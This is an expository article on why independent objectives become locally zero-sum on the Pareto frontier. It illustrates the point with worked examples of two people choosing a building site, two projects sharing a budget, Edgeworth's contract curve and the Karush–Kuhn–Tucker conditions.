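# Local zero-sumness on the Pareto frontier between independent objectives

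## Objectives, joint improvements and the Pareto frontier

Many choices must satisfy more than one standard. A traveller wants a journey that is both fast and cheap, and a town council wants a bus route that suits two neighbourhoods. Multi-objective optimization, a field of mathematics and operations research, studies such choices, and economists study the same structure when the standards belong to different people. Both fields use the Pareto frontier, which is the set of outcomes that cannot be improved by one standard without becoming worse by another. It is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist.

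Two people who wish each other no harm can still end up opposed when they reach the Pareto frontier. Suppose they have to decide where to put a building that both will use. At first they agree easily, because many changes to the plan help both of them. Once they have made those changes, every remaining change that helps one hurts the other. They still want exactly what they wanted at the start, though an observer who arrived at this point might conclude that they had always wanted opposite things.

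### Options and outcomes

An objective assigns each option a numerical score that someone wants to be higher, or that some process tends to raise. Examples include an agent's utility function, which gives higher numbers to whatever the agent prefers, and the top speed of a car. A quantity that people want to be low, such as a price, becomes an objective if we put a minus sign in front of it. An option is anything the chooser can pick, and its outcome is the list of its scores on the objectives.

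A Pareto improvement, or joint improvement, is a change that raises at least one objective and lowers none. A change that helps Ben and doesn't affect Ann still counts. If switching from one option to another would be a Pareto improvement, the second option dominates the first. An option is efficient if no available option dominates it, and the outcomes of the efficient options make up the Pareto frontier.

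*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2024), a set of lecture notes from Leiden University, illustrates these definitions with four cars and a buyer who cares about price and top speed. The Beetle costs €3,000 and reaches 120 km/h, the BMW €50,000 and 210 km/h, the Lincoln €60,000 and 130 km/h, and the Ferrari €100,000 and 232 km/h. The BMW dominates the Lincoln because it is cheaper and faster. Among the Beetle, the BMW and the Ferrari, each faster car costs more, so none dominates another. All three are efficient, and the definitions don't help the buyer choose between them.

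Whether an option is efficient depends on which options are available and which objectives count. If the buyer refuses to own a silver car, the BMW is no longer an option and the Lincoln becomes efficient, though the Lincoln is unchanged. The Lincoln also becomes efficient if the buyer wants a long car, because at eight metres it is the longest of the four. With infinitely many options, there may be no frontier. For example, if two people both want a larger number and may name any number, a joint improvement is always possible.

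Options and outcomes belong to different spaces, so it helps to keep them apart. A car is an option, and its price and top speed, such as €50,000 and 210 km/h, are its outcome. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the efficient options the Pareto set and their outcomes the Pareto front. Several options can share one outcome, and the two sets can have quite different shapes, as the next example shows.

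### Two people and one site

Ann and Ben have to choose one location on a flat map. A site (x, y) lies x units east and y units north of Ann's ideal spot, which is therefore (0, 0). Ben's ideal spot is (10, 0). Each scores a site at 100 minus the squared distance from it to their own ideal:

Ann's score = 100 − x² − y²

Ben's score = 100 − (x − 10)² − y²

Neither formula contains the other person's score. Ann doesn't mind how Ben fares, and Ben doesn't mind how Ann fares.

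Suppose they start with the site (5, 5), which gives each of them 50. Moving south to (5, 3) gives each 66, and moving on to (5, 1) gives each 74. At (5, 0) each has 75, and no further move can raise both scores.

The efficient sites are those on the segment between the two ideals, the sites (s, 0) with s between 0 and 10. Any site off the east–west line through the ideals is dominated, because moving it due north or south onto the line brings it closer to both ideals. A site on the line but west of Ann's ideal is also dominated, because both people prefer Ann's ideal to it, and in the same way Ben's ideal dominates every site on the line to its east. Nothing dominates a site (s, 0) on the segment. A site at least as good for Ann must lie within distance s of (0, 0), and a site at least as good for Ben must lie within distance 10 − s of (10, 0). The radii of these two discs add up to 10,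 the distance between their centres, so the discs meet only at (s, 0).

The efficient sites are therefore exactly those on the segment. The economist Francis Edgeworth's contract curve applies the same idea to two people trading goods. *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* (Toure, Auger and colleagues, 2018) proves that the efficient sites form this segment in any number of dimensions. The proof also covers people who weigh some directions more heavily than others, provided that both use the same relative weights. If their relative weights differ, the efficient sites still form a continuous path from one ideal to the other, but the path may bend. If a third person scores sites in the same way and has an ideal off the line, a formula that Auger and colleagues derive shows that the efficient sites fill the triangle between the three ideals.

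Site (s, 0) gives Ann 100 − s² and Ben 100 − (10 − s)². Here are the scores at a few sites, with (5, 5) for comparison:

| Site | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| (0, 0) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| (2, 0) | 96 | 36 | 132 |
| (5, 0) | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| (8, 0) | 36 | 96 | 132 |
| (10, 0) | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The efficient sites form a straight line on the map, but plotting Ben's score against Ann's for those sites gives a curve that bulges outward. The shape of that curve depends on how the two people score the sites. If they used 10 minus the distance instead of 100 minus the squared distance, each would rank the sites in the same order as before, so the same sites would be efficient, but the frontier would be a straight line, with Ann scoring 10 − s and Ben scoring s. Toure and colleagues prove that any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the set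 of efficient sites unchanged.

As with the cars, which sites are efficient depends on which are available. If a river covers everything south of the line y = 1, the efficient sites become the points (s, 1), the nearest dry points to the old segment. Ann and Ben would both gain from moving the site one unit south from (5, 1), but they can't build in the river, so (5, 1) is efficient.

### Gradients and small steps

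The gradient of an objective points in the direction of change in the option that raises the objective fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction. It can be drawn as an arrow on the map. At (5, 5), Ann's gradient points south-west toward her ideal and Ben's points south-east toward his, each with a length of about 14 points per unit of distance. Since both arrows point partly south, a move due south raises both scores, each at a rate of 10 points per unit.

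That rate of 10 is accurate only for very small moves. At 10 points per unit, moving one unit south from (5, 5) should add 10 points, but it adds 9. A move of 0.1 should add 1 and adds 0.99, and a move of 0.01 should add 0.1 and adds 0.0999. The error is the square of the step, so as the step shrinks, the error becomes negligible beside the gain. A statement holds "to first order" when it is accurate for very small changes, ignoring effects that shrink with the square of the change. Emmerich and Deutz explain geometrically that a smooth function looks like a flat slope close up, and its gradient points straight up that slope.

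### Why "zero-sum" needs the word "local"

In game theory, a situation is zero-sum if the players' scores add up to zero in every outcome, and constant-sum if they add up to the same number in every outcome. When there are two players, either condition means that whatever one gains, the other loses.

The difference between "zero-sum" and "constant-sum" matters less than it seems. Abram Demski's LessWrong essay *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* uses the game of matching pennies, in which Alice wins if two coins show the same face and Bob wins if they don't. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the total is always 1. Subtracting a half from every score makes the total always 0. Multiplying Alice's original scores by 100 makes the total 100 when she wins and 1 when Bob wins, so the game is no longer constant-sum. It is still the same game, because adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying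 it by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it describes. Demski points out that after any such rescaling, all the outcomes still lie on one straight line of negative slope. Equivalently, some weighted sum of the two scores, with fixed positive weights, is the same for every outcome. In the rescaled game the weights are 1 for Alice and 100 for Bob.

Ann and Ben are not in a zero-sum game, since moving from (5, 5) to (5, 0) gave each of them 25 points. Even along the frontier, no single pair of weights keeps their weighted total constant, because the frontier is curved. Over a small enough piece of the frontier, however, some weighted total is constant to first order. When the site moves from (5, 0) to (5.1, 0), Ann loses 1.01 points and Ben gains 0.99, so that total weights them equally. From (2, 0) to (2.1, 0), Ann loses 0.41 and Ben gains 1.59, so it counts Ann's points four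 times. The same weights fail over a longer move. From (2, 0) to (5, 0), Ann loses 21 points and Ben gains 39, a ratio of less than two to one.

Two objectives are locally zero-sum at a point on the frontier if, for small moves along the frontier from that point, some fixed positive weighted sum of them stays constant to first order, and one gains only as the other loses. The weights may differ from point to point. The unweighted total can change, and it does on most of Ann and Ben's frontier. A move from (0, 0) to (5, 0) raises it from 100 to 150, though Ann loses 25 points. People often confuse a rising total with mutual benefit. *Positive sum doesn’t mean “win-win”* (2026), another LessWrong post, illustrates the difference with a deal in which one party gains $5 and the other loses $2. The sum is positive, but the deal is not a Pareto improvement.

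At any outcome on the Pareto frontier of two objectives, every available change that raises one lowers the other, unless both are already at their best and neither can gain. Wherever the frontier has a finite downward slope, the two objectives are locally zero-sum, even if neither one's success or failure is good or bad in itself by the other's standard.

The part about every available change follows directly from the definition of the frontier, because a change that raised one objective without lowering the other would be a Pareto improvement, and there are none on the frontier. The part about local zero-sumness is harder to establish because it requires gains and losses to come at a definite rate. The exception would arise if Ben's ideal spot were also (0, 0). He and Ann would then move the site there together, both would score 100, and the frontier would consist of that one outcome. Because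 their ideals are actually ten units apart, no site gives them both 100.

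## What makes objectives independent, and what ties them together

Ann and Ben's objectives are independent in the sense that neither cares how well the other does. Statisticians and engineers also use "independent" for other properties, some of which these objectives lack, so a claim about independent objectives can be true in one sense of the word and false in another.

### Four meanings of "independent"

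In the claim that independent objectives become opposed at the Pareto frontier, "independent" means that neither objective counts the other's success or failure as good or bad in itself. We can test for this by changing how well one objective does while holding fixed everything else that could affect the other. Suppose Ann and Ben have settled on a site for a building, and Ann then moves house, which brings her ideal spot closer to the site and raises her score. Ben's score stays the same because the building is as far from his ideal spot as before. If he envied her, his score would fall even though the building hadn't moved.

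Two objectives are statistically independent across a collection of options when an option's score on one gives no information about its score on the other. This can be true even when one person resents the other's success. Suppose Ann's score is her pay, and Ben's score is his own pay minus hers, so every unit she earns counts against him. They can choose among four joint job offers, which would pay Ann and Ben 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 1, or 1 and 2. Ben's scores are then 0, 1, 0 and 1. Whether Ann earns 0 or 1, Ben scores 0 in one offer and 1 in the other, so the scores are statistically independent across these four offers.

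Engineers often use a more practical definition, in which objectives are independent if they depend on different decision variables, the quantities that the chooser sets. *Investigating Constraint Relationship in Evolutionary Many-Constraint Optimization* (Ming, Wang and Zhang, 2020) uses the word this way for constraints, which are requirements that a solution must meet. In its example, one constraint is 2 sin x₁ − 1 ≤ 0 and the other is x₂² − 1 ≤ 0, so each variable affects only one constraint. A large problem that divides like this is easier to solve because each part can be searched separately. Ann and Ben's problem doesn't divide, because both scores depend on both coordinates of the site.

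Finally, the gradients of two objectives may be at right angles. A small step along one objective's gradient then leaves the other objective unchanged to first order. Ann and Ben's gradients are at right angles at the site (5, 5), where a step of 0.1 towards Ann's ideal raises her score by about 1.4 points and lowers Ben's by only 0.01. The gradients are at right angles only at certain sites, and at (5, 0), halfway between the two ideals, they point in exactly opposite directions.

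Objectives that depend on different variables have gradients at right angles everywhere, because each gradient points only along its own variables. Objectives that share variables can also have gradients at right angles everywhere, as x + y and x − y do. The angle can change with the units of measurement. If a surveyor records north–south distances in half-units and leaves east–west distances alone, the angle between Ann's and Ben's gradients at the same site becomes about 127 degrees, even though the change of units doesn't affect whether Ann and Ben care about each other's success.

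### Classifying objectives by their outcomes

Optimization research usually classifies pairs of objectives by how their scores vary together, regardless of what anyone values. In *On the Evolutionary Optimisation of Many Conflicting Objectives*, Purshouse and Fleming (2003) call it conflict when a change improves one objective and worsens the other, and harmony when a change improves both. They add that the same two objectives can have both relations in a single problem.

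*Identifying Correlations in Understanding and Solving Many-Objective Optimisation Problems* (Chugh, Gaspar-Cunha and colleagues) reports that Purshouse and Fleming first divide pairs of objectives into independent and dependent ones, then divide the dependent ones into conflict and harmony. Two options are evidence of conflict if one is better on the first objective and worse on the second, and evidence of harmony if one is better on both. The objectives are in total conflict if every pair of options is evidence of conflict, and total harmony is defined in the same way.

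Ann and Ben's objectives are partly in harmony and partly in conflict. Both people prefer the site (5, 0) to (5, 5), which is evidence of harmony. Ann prefers (2, 0) to (8, 0) and Ben prefers (8, 0), which is evidence of conflict. But an analyst who looks only at efficient sites will find evidence of conflict in every pair and conclude that the objectives are in total conflict.

If the frontier between two objectives has more than one point, moving from one point to another improves one objective and worsens the other, because no outcome on the frontier dominates another. An analyst who sees only outcomes on the frontier therefore can't tell whether the two people who hold these objectives are indifferent to each other, fond of each other or hostile.

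With three or more objectives, two of them can improve together along part of the frontier while a third gets worse. Zhen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Multiobjective Test Problems with Degenerate Pareto Fronts*, construct a problem with three objectives to minimize. In one region the first two are equal, so they rise and fall together. In the other region a separate variable divides a sum between those two, so for any given sum, lowering one raises the other.

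A single number for the whole frontier can hide such a difference between regions. Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and Atkin (2025), in *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships*, adopt Purshouse and Fleming's three classes and begin by calculating a rank correlation for each pair of objectives. In their example, again with three costs, the correlation would suggest that two of the costs are independent, but these two conflict wherever the first is below 0.5 and are in harmony wherever it is above. They warn that objectives classed as independent over the whole set of solutions may still involve trade-offs in part of it. The example needs the third cost because, with only two objectives, moving between any two distinct efficient outcomes improves one objective and worsens the other, so the correlation would be −1.

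*LLM-Based Evaluation Planning for Heterogeneous Optimization* (2026) also rejects rank correlation as a measure of conflict, and instead measures conflict by how sharply the frontier bends. The average turn between neighbouring segments is 0.03 degrees for ZDT1, a standard test problem that the paper treats as low in conflict, and 4.2 degrees for Kursawe, which it treats as high in conflict. This measures how much the rate of trade-off varies along the frontier, not whether there is a trade-off. When Ann and Ben score sites by plain distance, their frontier doesn't bend, yet for each point that one gains, the other loses one.

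### Two projects and one budget

Even objectives that depend on different variables, and whose gradients are at right angles everywhere, can become opposed when they share a limited resource. Suppose two projects share 100 hours of work. The first gets a hours and scores √a, and the second gets b hours and scores √b. Additional hours help less and less. The first 25 bring a project 5 points, and the next 25 bring about 2 more. Neither score depends on the other project's hours, so the only connection between the projects is that a + b can't exceed 100.

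| Units for first project | Units for second project | Unused units | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 36 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| 49 | 49 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| 36 | 64 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 64 | 36 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At 36 units each, 28 units are unused, so both projects can grow until they have used the whole budget. At 50 units each, one more unit for the first project has to come from the second. The first score then rises by 0.070, to √51, and the second falls by 0.071, to √49. Every split that uses all 100 units is efficient. For these splits, the squares of the two scores add up to 100, so the frontier is a quarter of a circle with radius 10.

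This opposition does not appear in the gradients. Each project's gradient points towards more units for that project. At 50 units each, giving more to both projects would still raise both scores, as it would at 36, but the budget rules it out. In the site example, by contrast, Ann and Ben could move the building in any direction from (5, 0), but no direction is good for both of them.

On the frontier, the projects use all 100 units, so b equals 100 − a and the second score is √(100 − a). Both scores now depend on a, and raising a helps one project and hurts the other. We can therefore describe the efficient splits with two variables and a limit, or with one shared variable. The trade-off is the same under both descriptions, which is a good reason not to define independence by which variables appear in a formula.

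Boyd's lecture slides for a Stanford optimization course give the general form of such problems. Each of two objectives has its own variables and constraints, and a "coupling" constraint involves both sets of variables. Boyd interprets coupling constraints as limits on resources that the two subproblems share. In the budget example, the coupling constraint is a + b − 100 ≤ 0.

Dietz, Klamroth and colleagues (2018), in *Introducing Multiobjective Complex Systems*, extend this picture to systems with many parts, each with its own objectives and decision-maker. One of their examples is a vehicle, for which separate teams design the tyres, the engine and the batteries. The parts may share constraints or "global" variables. Because of these connections, Dietz and colleagues note, optimizing each part by itself is generally not enough.

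They also describe a technique that shows how similar a shared decision is to a shared budget. An analyst can give each part its own copy of a global variable and add a constraint that the copies be equal. For Ann and Ben, this means letting each choose a site and then requiring the two sites to be the same. Without that requirement, Ann would build at (0, 0), Ben would build at (10, 0), and each would score 100. Ann and Ben are opposed only because they have to share one building, just as the projects are opposed because they have to share one budget.

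### Taking the limit away

If each project instead has its own 100 units, with no transfers between them, each can use its full allowance and score 10. The outcome (10, 10) dominates every other outcome, so the frontier shrinks to that single point. There is no trade-off, because neither project can score higher, even at the other's expense.

The trade-off vanished because neither project can now use the other's units, not because the total rose to 200. If the projects drew on a common stock of 200 units, a split of 100 each would again give (10, 10), but a split of 150 and 50 would give about (12.2, 7.1), and neither outcome dominates the other. Scarcity alone doesn't produce the trade-off either. If each project has 50 units that it can't transfer, the frontier is the single point (7.07, 7.07), whereas with a common stock of 100 units that outcome was one of infinitely many on the frontier.

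This reasoning applies well beyond budgets. Suppose one objective depends only on one part of a decision, the other depends only on another part, and any choice for the first part can be combined with any choice for the second. If each objective has a best choice for its own part, the chooser can combine the two into an option that is best for both objectives, and its outcome is the only point on the frontier.

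A single decision can have separate parts in this way. Suppose Ann and Ben still have to agree on a site for one building, but Ann cares only about its east–west position, x, and Ben only about its north–south position, y. Ann scores a site at 100 − x². Ben now wants the building four units north of the line through the old ideals, so he scores a site at 100 − (y − 4)². The site (0, 4) gives both of them the maximum of 100.

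The trade-off returns if something links the two coordinates. Suppose they may build only beside a road that runs north-east from (0, 0), so that every available site has the form (s, s). Ann wants s to be 0 and Ben wants it to be 4. At (2, 2) each scores 96, and any move along the road helps one and hurts the other. The road limits where they can build but doesn't change their objectives. The car buyer in the lecture notes by Emmerich and Deutz faces a similar restriction. A car with the Beetle's price and the Ferrari's top speed would be best on both counts, but no such car is for sale.

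### Goals that fit within the budget

Goals that share a limited resource don't trade off if there is enough of it to satisfy them all completely. Suppose mending a roof takes 30 hours, mending a fence takes 60, and each job scores one point per useful hour. Someone with 100 hours for both jobs can finish them with 10 hours left over, so the frontier is the single outcome (30, 60).

If the fence takes 80 hours, the two jobs need 110 hours, and the budget is 10 hours short. Giving the roof fewer than 20 hours would now be wasteful, because the fence can't use more than 80. The frontier therefore runs from (20, 80) to (30, 70), and along it each hour given to one job is taken from the other. The jobs compete only for the last 10 hours. During the first 90, the chooser can work on either job without reducing what the other will eventually get.

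Researchers disagree about how common such easy cases are. Emmerich and Deutz call solutions that are ideal on every objective the exception, while Chugh and colleagues describe problems with objectives that don't conflict as common in practice. Neither claim is based on a count of real problems. The research literature may also give a skewed impression because, according to Pinheiro and colleagues, it often concentrates on strongly conflicting objectives, which are harder for algorithms. They also report that in 2011, researchers calculated the correlations between objectives in a well-known set of vehicle-routing problems, concluded that the set was unsuitable for testing multi-objective methods, and built a new one.

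### Which premise carries the weight

The two projects conflict because a limit prevents both from having their best outcome, and this conflict would remain even if their managers cared considerably about each other's projects. Suppose the second project's manager comes to care about the first project and scores each split at √b + ½√a. Her objective is no longer independent of the first project's, since she counts its success as good in itself. Her favourite split changes from 0 units for the first project and 100 for her own to 20 and 80. Splits that give the first project fewer than 20 units drop off the frontier, because a transfer to it would now help both sides. Beyond 20 units, every transfer to the first project raises its score and lowers hers. At 50 units each she scores 10.61, and moving one more unit to the first project reduces this to 10.57.

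So objectives can be opposed at the frontier without being independent. When each project had its own 100 units, the objectives were independent but not opposed. Opposition arises when no available option gives both objectives their best. For independent objectives, a shared limit creates this situation if fully satisfying one objective leaves too little for the other. Independence matters for explaining the opposition because it means neither project gains from the other's failure itself, only from the units that failure might free.

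## Why the end of joint improvement means opposition at the margin

On the Pareto frontier, any gain for one objective is by definition a loss for the other. Local zero-sumness also requires these gains and losses to come at a definite rate, which we need some calculus to show.

### Edgeworth's contract curve

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth considers two people who each act only from self-interest. Their utilities depend on two quantities, x and y, which they have agreed to change only by mutual consent. In an exchange, for example, x and y could be the amounts of two goods that change hands. Edgeworth looks for the points where the two would refuse to move any further. At these points no tiny step raises both utilities, and a step that raises one lowers the other. He calls the set of such points the contract curve.

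At any point, each person has a "line of indifference", along which a tiny step leaves their utility unchanged. Their "line of preference", now called the gradient, is perpendicular to it and points in the direction they most want to go. Each person accepts steps on only one side of their line of indifference. At Ann and Ben's site (5, 5), Ann accepts steps to the south-west side of her line and Ben accepts steps to the south-east side of his, so both accept any direction between south-west and south-east. At (5, 0), the two lines of indifference coincide, both running north–south. Ann accepts only steps with some westward movement and Ben only steps with some eastward movement, so they can't agree on any step. In Edgeworth's terms, their lines of preference coincide but point in opposite directions.

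Edgeworth turns this into an equation. On the contract curve, Ann's rate of gain per unit moved east times Ben's rate per unit moved north equals Ann's northward rate times Ben's eastward rate. At the site (x, y), Ann's rates are −2x eastward and −2y northward, while Ben's are 20 − 2x and −2y, so the equation simplifies to 40y = 0. Its solutions are all the sites on the east–west line through the two ideals, including those beyond the ideals. At (12, 0), for instance, both lines of preference point west, and Ann and Ben would both prefer to move the site to (10, 0). This is why Edgeworth describes his equation as necessary but not sufficient.

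Edgeworth's own illustration is very close to the site example. He imagines two overlapping spheres, each cut in half by the page. The height of each sphere's upper half above a point on the page is one person's utility there. Each person does best at the centre of their own sphere, and the contract curve is the line through the two centres. If each centre lies inside the other sphere, the line extends past the centres while still under both spheres. Edgeworth calls the part between the centres "pure" and the parts beyond them "impure". A marker placed on an impure part moves to the nearer centre, because both people want it to go that way, while a marker placed between the centres stays where it is.

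Edgeworth shows that at a point on the contract curve, one person's change divided by the other's is the same for a small step in any direction. The sign of this ratio separates the two parts, because a small step can help both people unless the ratio is negative. At (5, 0), the ratio of Ann's change to Ben's is −1. At (12, 0) it is 6, since a small step west gives Ann about six points for every point it gives Ben.

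Edgeworth then applies the idea to Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday, with the wage and the amount of labour as the two quantities. Both men prefer some agreement on the curve to no agreement. Along the curve, though, Crusoe wants more labour for less pay and Friday wants the reverse, and their interests don't determine which agreement they will reach. Even with further terms, such as a share of the produce or rules about how the work is done, the possible settlements still form what Edgeworth calls "a sort of line", along which the two men's interests are "mutually antagonistic".

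He also derives the curve by holding one person's utility fixed and maximizing the other's. The sites that give Ben exactly 75 points form a circle of radius 5 around his ideal, and the best of them for Ann is (5, 0). For larger groups, he multiplies each utility by an unknown constant, adds the results, and requires the change in this sum to be zero. Modern proofs lead to the same kind of weighted sum.

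### From opposite gradients to a fixed weighted sum

The argument below applies when two scores are smooth at the current option, neither gradient is zero, and the parties can take a small step in any direction.

1. To first order, a small step changes a score by the length of the gradient, times the length of the step, times the cosine of the angle between them. The score therefore rises whenever that angle is less than 90 degrees.
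2. Shrink or stretch each gradient to length one, and add the two resulting arrows. If θ is the angle between the gradients, a step of t times this sum raises each score by t(1 + cos θ) times the length of its own gradient. This is positive unless θ is 180 degrees.
3. So unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, a joint improvement exists. At a frontier point there are none, so the first gradient must equal −λ times the second, for some positive number λ.
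4. It follows that for any small step, the change in the first score plus λ times the change in the second is zero to first order.

At (5, 5) the gradients are (−10, −10) for Ann and (10, −10) for Ben. Scaling each to length one and adding them gives an arrow pointing due south, the direction that helped both people equally. At (5, 0) the gradients are (−10, 0) and (10, 0), which are opposite, and λ is 1. A step of h east and k north from there changes Ann's score by −10h − h² − k² and Ben's by 10h − h² − k². The 10h terms cancel, so the total changes by −2(h² + k²). With h and k both 0.1, Ann loses 1.02 and Ben gains 0.98, so the total falls by only 0.04. At (2, 0) the gradients are (−4, 0) and (16, 0), so λ is a quarter, which is the same as counting Ann's points four times.

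The argument needs each assumption. Without smoothness, there may be no gradients to compare, as when a score has a kink or the options are four separate cars. If a gradient is zero, we can't scale it to length one. And if we can't move in some directions, the joint improvement in step 3 may be unavailable.

With more than two objectives, the gradients can add up to zero even though no two of them are opposite. Suppose a third person, Cleo, scores sites as Ann and Ben do and has her ideal at (5, 9). At (5, 3), Ann's gradient is (−10, −6), Ben's is (10, −6) and Cleo's is (0, 12), and the three add up to zero. Moving south would help Ann and Ben but hurt Cleo. *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (Sampaio, 2026) proves the general result from Gordan's theorem, a standard fact about systems of linear inequalities. At any point, either some direction improves every objective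 to first order, or some nonnegative weights, not all zero, make the weighted gradients add up to zero, but never both.

A point where such weights exist is called Pareto stationary. Roy, So and Ma note in *Optimization on Pareto sets* (2023) that Pareto stationarity is necessary for Pareto optimality, or efficiency. For two objectives, Emmerich and Deutz reduce the condition to either one gradient being zero or the two gradients lying along the same line. Edgeworth's impure parts show why it also matters whether the gradients point in the same direction or in opposite directions.

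### When limits close off some directions

In the budget example, the two projects' gradients are at right angles everywhere, even on the frontier, so they never become opposite. Kuhn and Tucker published the conditions for problems of this kind, now called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, in *Nonlinear Programming* (1951).

The idea is to give the limit a gradient as well. The number of unused units is 100 − a − b, and it can't fall below zero. Each unit given to either project reduces it by one, so its gradient is (−1, −1). When all 100 units are in use, the limit is "binding", and the permitted steps are those that leave the number of unused units the same or raise it. At an efficient split where this limit is the only one that binds and neither project's gradient is zero, there are positive weights for the two projects, and a multiplier for the limit that is zero or positive, such that

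weighted sum of the projects' gradients + multiplier × gradient of the unused units = 0.

To first order, the weighted change in the scores from any small step is therefore minus the multiplier times the increase in unused units. This is zero if the step keeps the whole budget in use, and zero or negative if it leaves units idle. A step that raised both scores would make the weighted change positive, so no permitted step can raise both to first order.

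At 50 units each, the projects' gradients are (0.071, 0) and (0, 0.071). With both weights equal to 1, a multiplier of 0.071 balances them. Here are the exact effects of some steps from that split:

| Change in units, first and second project | Units left unused | First score | Second score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | 0 | +0.070 | −0.071 | −0.001 |
| −1, 0 | 1 | −0.071 | 0 | −0.071 |
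| −2, +1 | 1 | −0.143 | +0.070 | −0.073 |
| −1, −1 | 2 | −0.071 | −0.071 | −0.142 |

The frontier guarantees only that neither side can gain without a loss to the other. Both can still lose by wasting what they have, as in the last step. At the split of 36 and 64, moving one unit to the first project raises its score by 0.083 and lowers the second's by 0.063. These changes nearly cancel when the first project's score is weighted by 3 and the second's by 4.

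The same conditions explain why Ann and Ben can be stuck at (5, 1) when a river covers everything to the south. Their gradients there, (−10, −2) and (10, −2), aren't opposite, but they sum to (0, −4), which points into the water. A step along the bank leaves their total unchanged to first order, and a step of 0.1 inland lowers each of their scores by 0.21 points.

If the projects must use exactly 100 units, none can be left unused, so every permitted step stays on the limit and the weighted change is zero to first order for each. *An accelerated primal-dual flow for linearly constrained multiobjective optimization* (2025) gives the condition for limits that are linear equations, such as a + b = 100.

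The conditions can fail where the permitted region has a sharp tip. Kuhn and Tucker describe a region between the line x₂ = 0 and the curve x₂ = (1 − x₁)³ that narrows to a tip at (1, 0). x₁ is largest at the tip. But both edges are horizontal there, so to first order a further increase in x₁ appears to be permitted, and no multipliers can cancel the gradient of x₁. Kuhn and Tucker rule out such tips by assuming that every direction that looks permitted to first order is the start of some path that stays inside the region. The budget limit meets this requirement because it is a straight line.

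### A straight line above the outcomes

Gradients describe only small steps. For many problems, a geometric argument about the outcomes, rather than the options, covers steps of any size.

We can plot every available outcome as a point, with Ann's score on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis, and add every point that is worse for one or both of them and better for neither. We assume that the resulting set is convex, meaning that the segment between any two of its points stays inside it. This is true if the options form a convex set and each score is concave. A score is concave if, at any point on the segment between two options, it is at least as high as a straight-line estimate from the scores at the two ends. Ann's and Ben's scores are concave, and so are the square roots in the budget example.

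For any outcome on the frontier, the outcomes that would be better for both people fill the quadrant above and to the right of it, and none of them is available. The quadrant and the available set are both convex and don't overlap, so by a standard theorem some straight line separates them. This supporting line passes through the frontier outcome, and all available outcomes lie on it or on the side away from the quadrant. If the line slopes downward, it corresponds to a weighted sum with positive weights, and the frontier outcome has the highest available value of that sum.

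For Ann and Ben, we can check this exactly. Their unweighted total at any site is

150 − 2(x − 5)² − 2y²,

which is highest at (5, 0). If Ann's points count four times, the total becomes

420 − 5(x − 2)² − 5y²,

which is highest at (2, 0). So no site anywhere on the map beats (2, 0) by this second measure, and in particular no distant site could be better for both people.

Kuhn and Tucker prove a general version for concave, differentiable objectives and limits. Except at an unusual kind of point discussed below, an option is efficient if and only if it maximizes some weighted sum of the objectives, with positive weights, among the permitted options. The supporting line doesn't require gradients, so it exists even where a score has a kink. At a kink, however, several supporting lines with different slopes may pass through the same outcome, and then there is no single rate of exchange.

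Without convexity, the line may not exist. Suppose each of the two projects benefits more from each additional unit than from the one before, so that a units give a score of a²/100. An even split gives each project a score of 25 and is efficient, because any transfer hurts one of them. Giving all 100 units to one project yields scores of (100, 0) or (0, 100), and any downward-sloping line through (25, 25) has at least one of these outcomes above it. The projects are still locally zero-sum at the even split, since moving one unit raises one score by 1.01 and lowers the other by 0.99. The local result depends on the frontier's slope at a point, and a frontier can have a slope there whether it bends inward or outward.

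### When a gradient is zero

Ann's ideal, (0, 0), is on the frontier, but her gradient there is zero. If the site moves 0.1 units towards Ben, she loses 0.01 points and he gains 1.99. If it moves 0.01 units, she loses 0.0001 and he gains about 0.2. Her loss shrinks with the square of the step, while his gain shrinks roughly in proportion to the step, so no positive weights make the two cancel to first order. Ben can still gain only at Ann's expense, as the definition of the frontier requires. The objectives are therefore opposed at this point, but they are not locally zero-sum.

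Kuhn and Tucker noticed the same problem in an example with one variable, x, which can't be negative. The objectives are x and 2x − x². Raising x helps both until x reaches 1, where the second objective peaks. Raising x further helps the first and hurts the second. So x = 1 is efficient, but Kuhn and Tucker don't count it as a "proper" solution. They argue that it's usually natural to accept a second-order loss on one objective for a first-order gain on the other. Someone who cares at all about both objectives would therefore move a little past the peak, just as someone who gave any weight to Ben's score would move the site a little way from Ann's ideal.

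Both gradients are zero when both objectives are at their best, but they can also be zero when the objectives are completely opposed. If one score is x³ and the other is −x³, any gain in one is an equal loss in the other, yet both gradients are zero at x = 0.

### Opposite gradients away from the frontier

The gradient argument shows that gradients are opposite on the frontier, but a point with opposite gradients isn't always on the frontier. Suppose Ann and Ben have to place a waste incinerator instead of a building they will use, and each scores a site by its squared distance from their old ideal spot, where they live. At (5, 0) each scores 25. Ann's gradient is (10, 0) and Ben's is (−10, 0), so a small step east or west helps one and hurts the other. But a step of one unit north raises both scores to 26, so (5, 0) is not on the frontier. The gradients don't show this gain because it equals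 the square of the distance moved, which is zero to first order. Edgeworth found the same thing when he considered the lower halves of his spheres, where the line between the centres still satisfies his equation but some of the equilibria are unstable.

In *Global Analysis and Economics* (1975), the mathematician Stephen Smale defines the "critical Pareto set" as the points from which no path raises every utility at a positive rate. It contains all the efficient points but is often larger. One of his examples is the same as the site problem, and its critical set is just the segment between the two ideals. In another, the options are the points on the surface of a globe and the objectives are two of their three coordinates. The critical set there is two separate arcs. The points on one arc, where both coordinates are zero or positive, are efficient. On the other arc, both are zero or negative,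 and moving off it to either side raises both, except at its ends, where the move raises one coordinate and leaves the other at zero.

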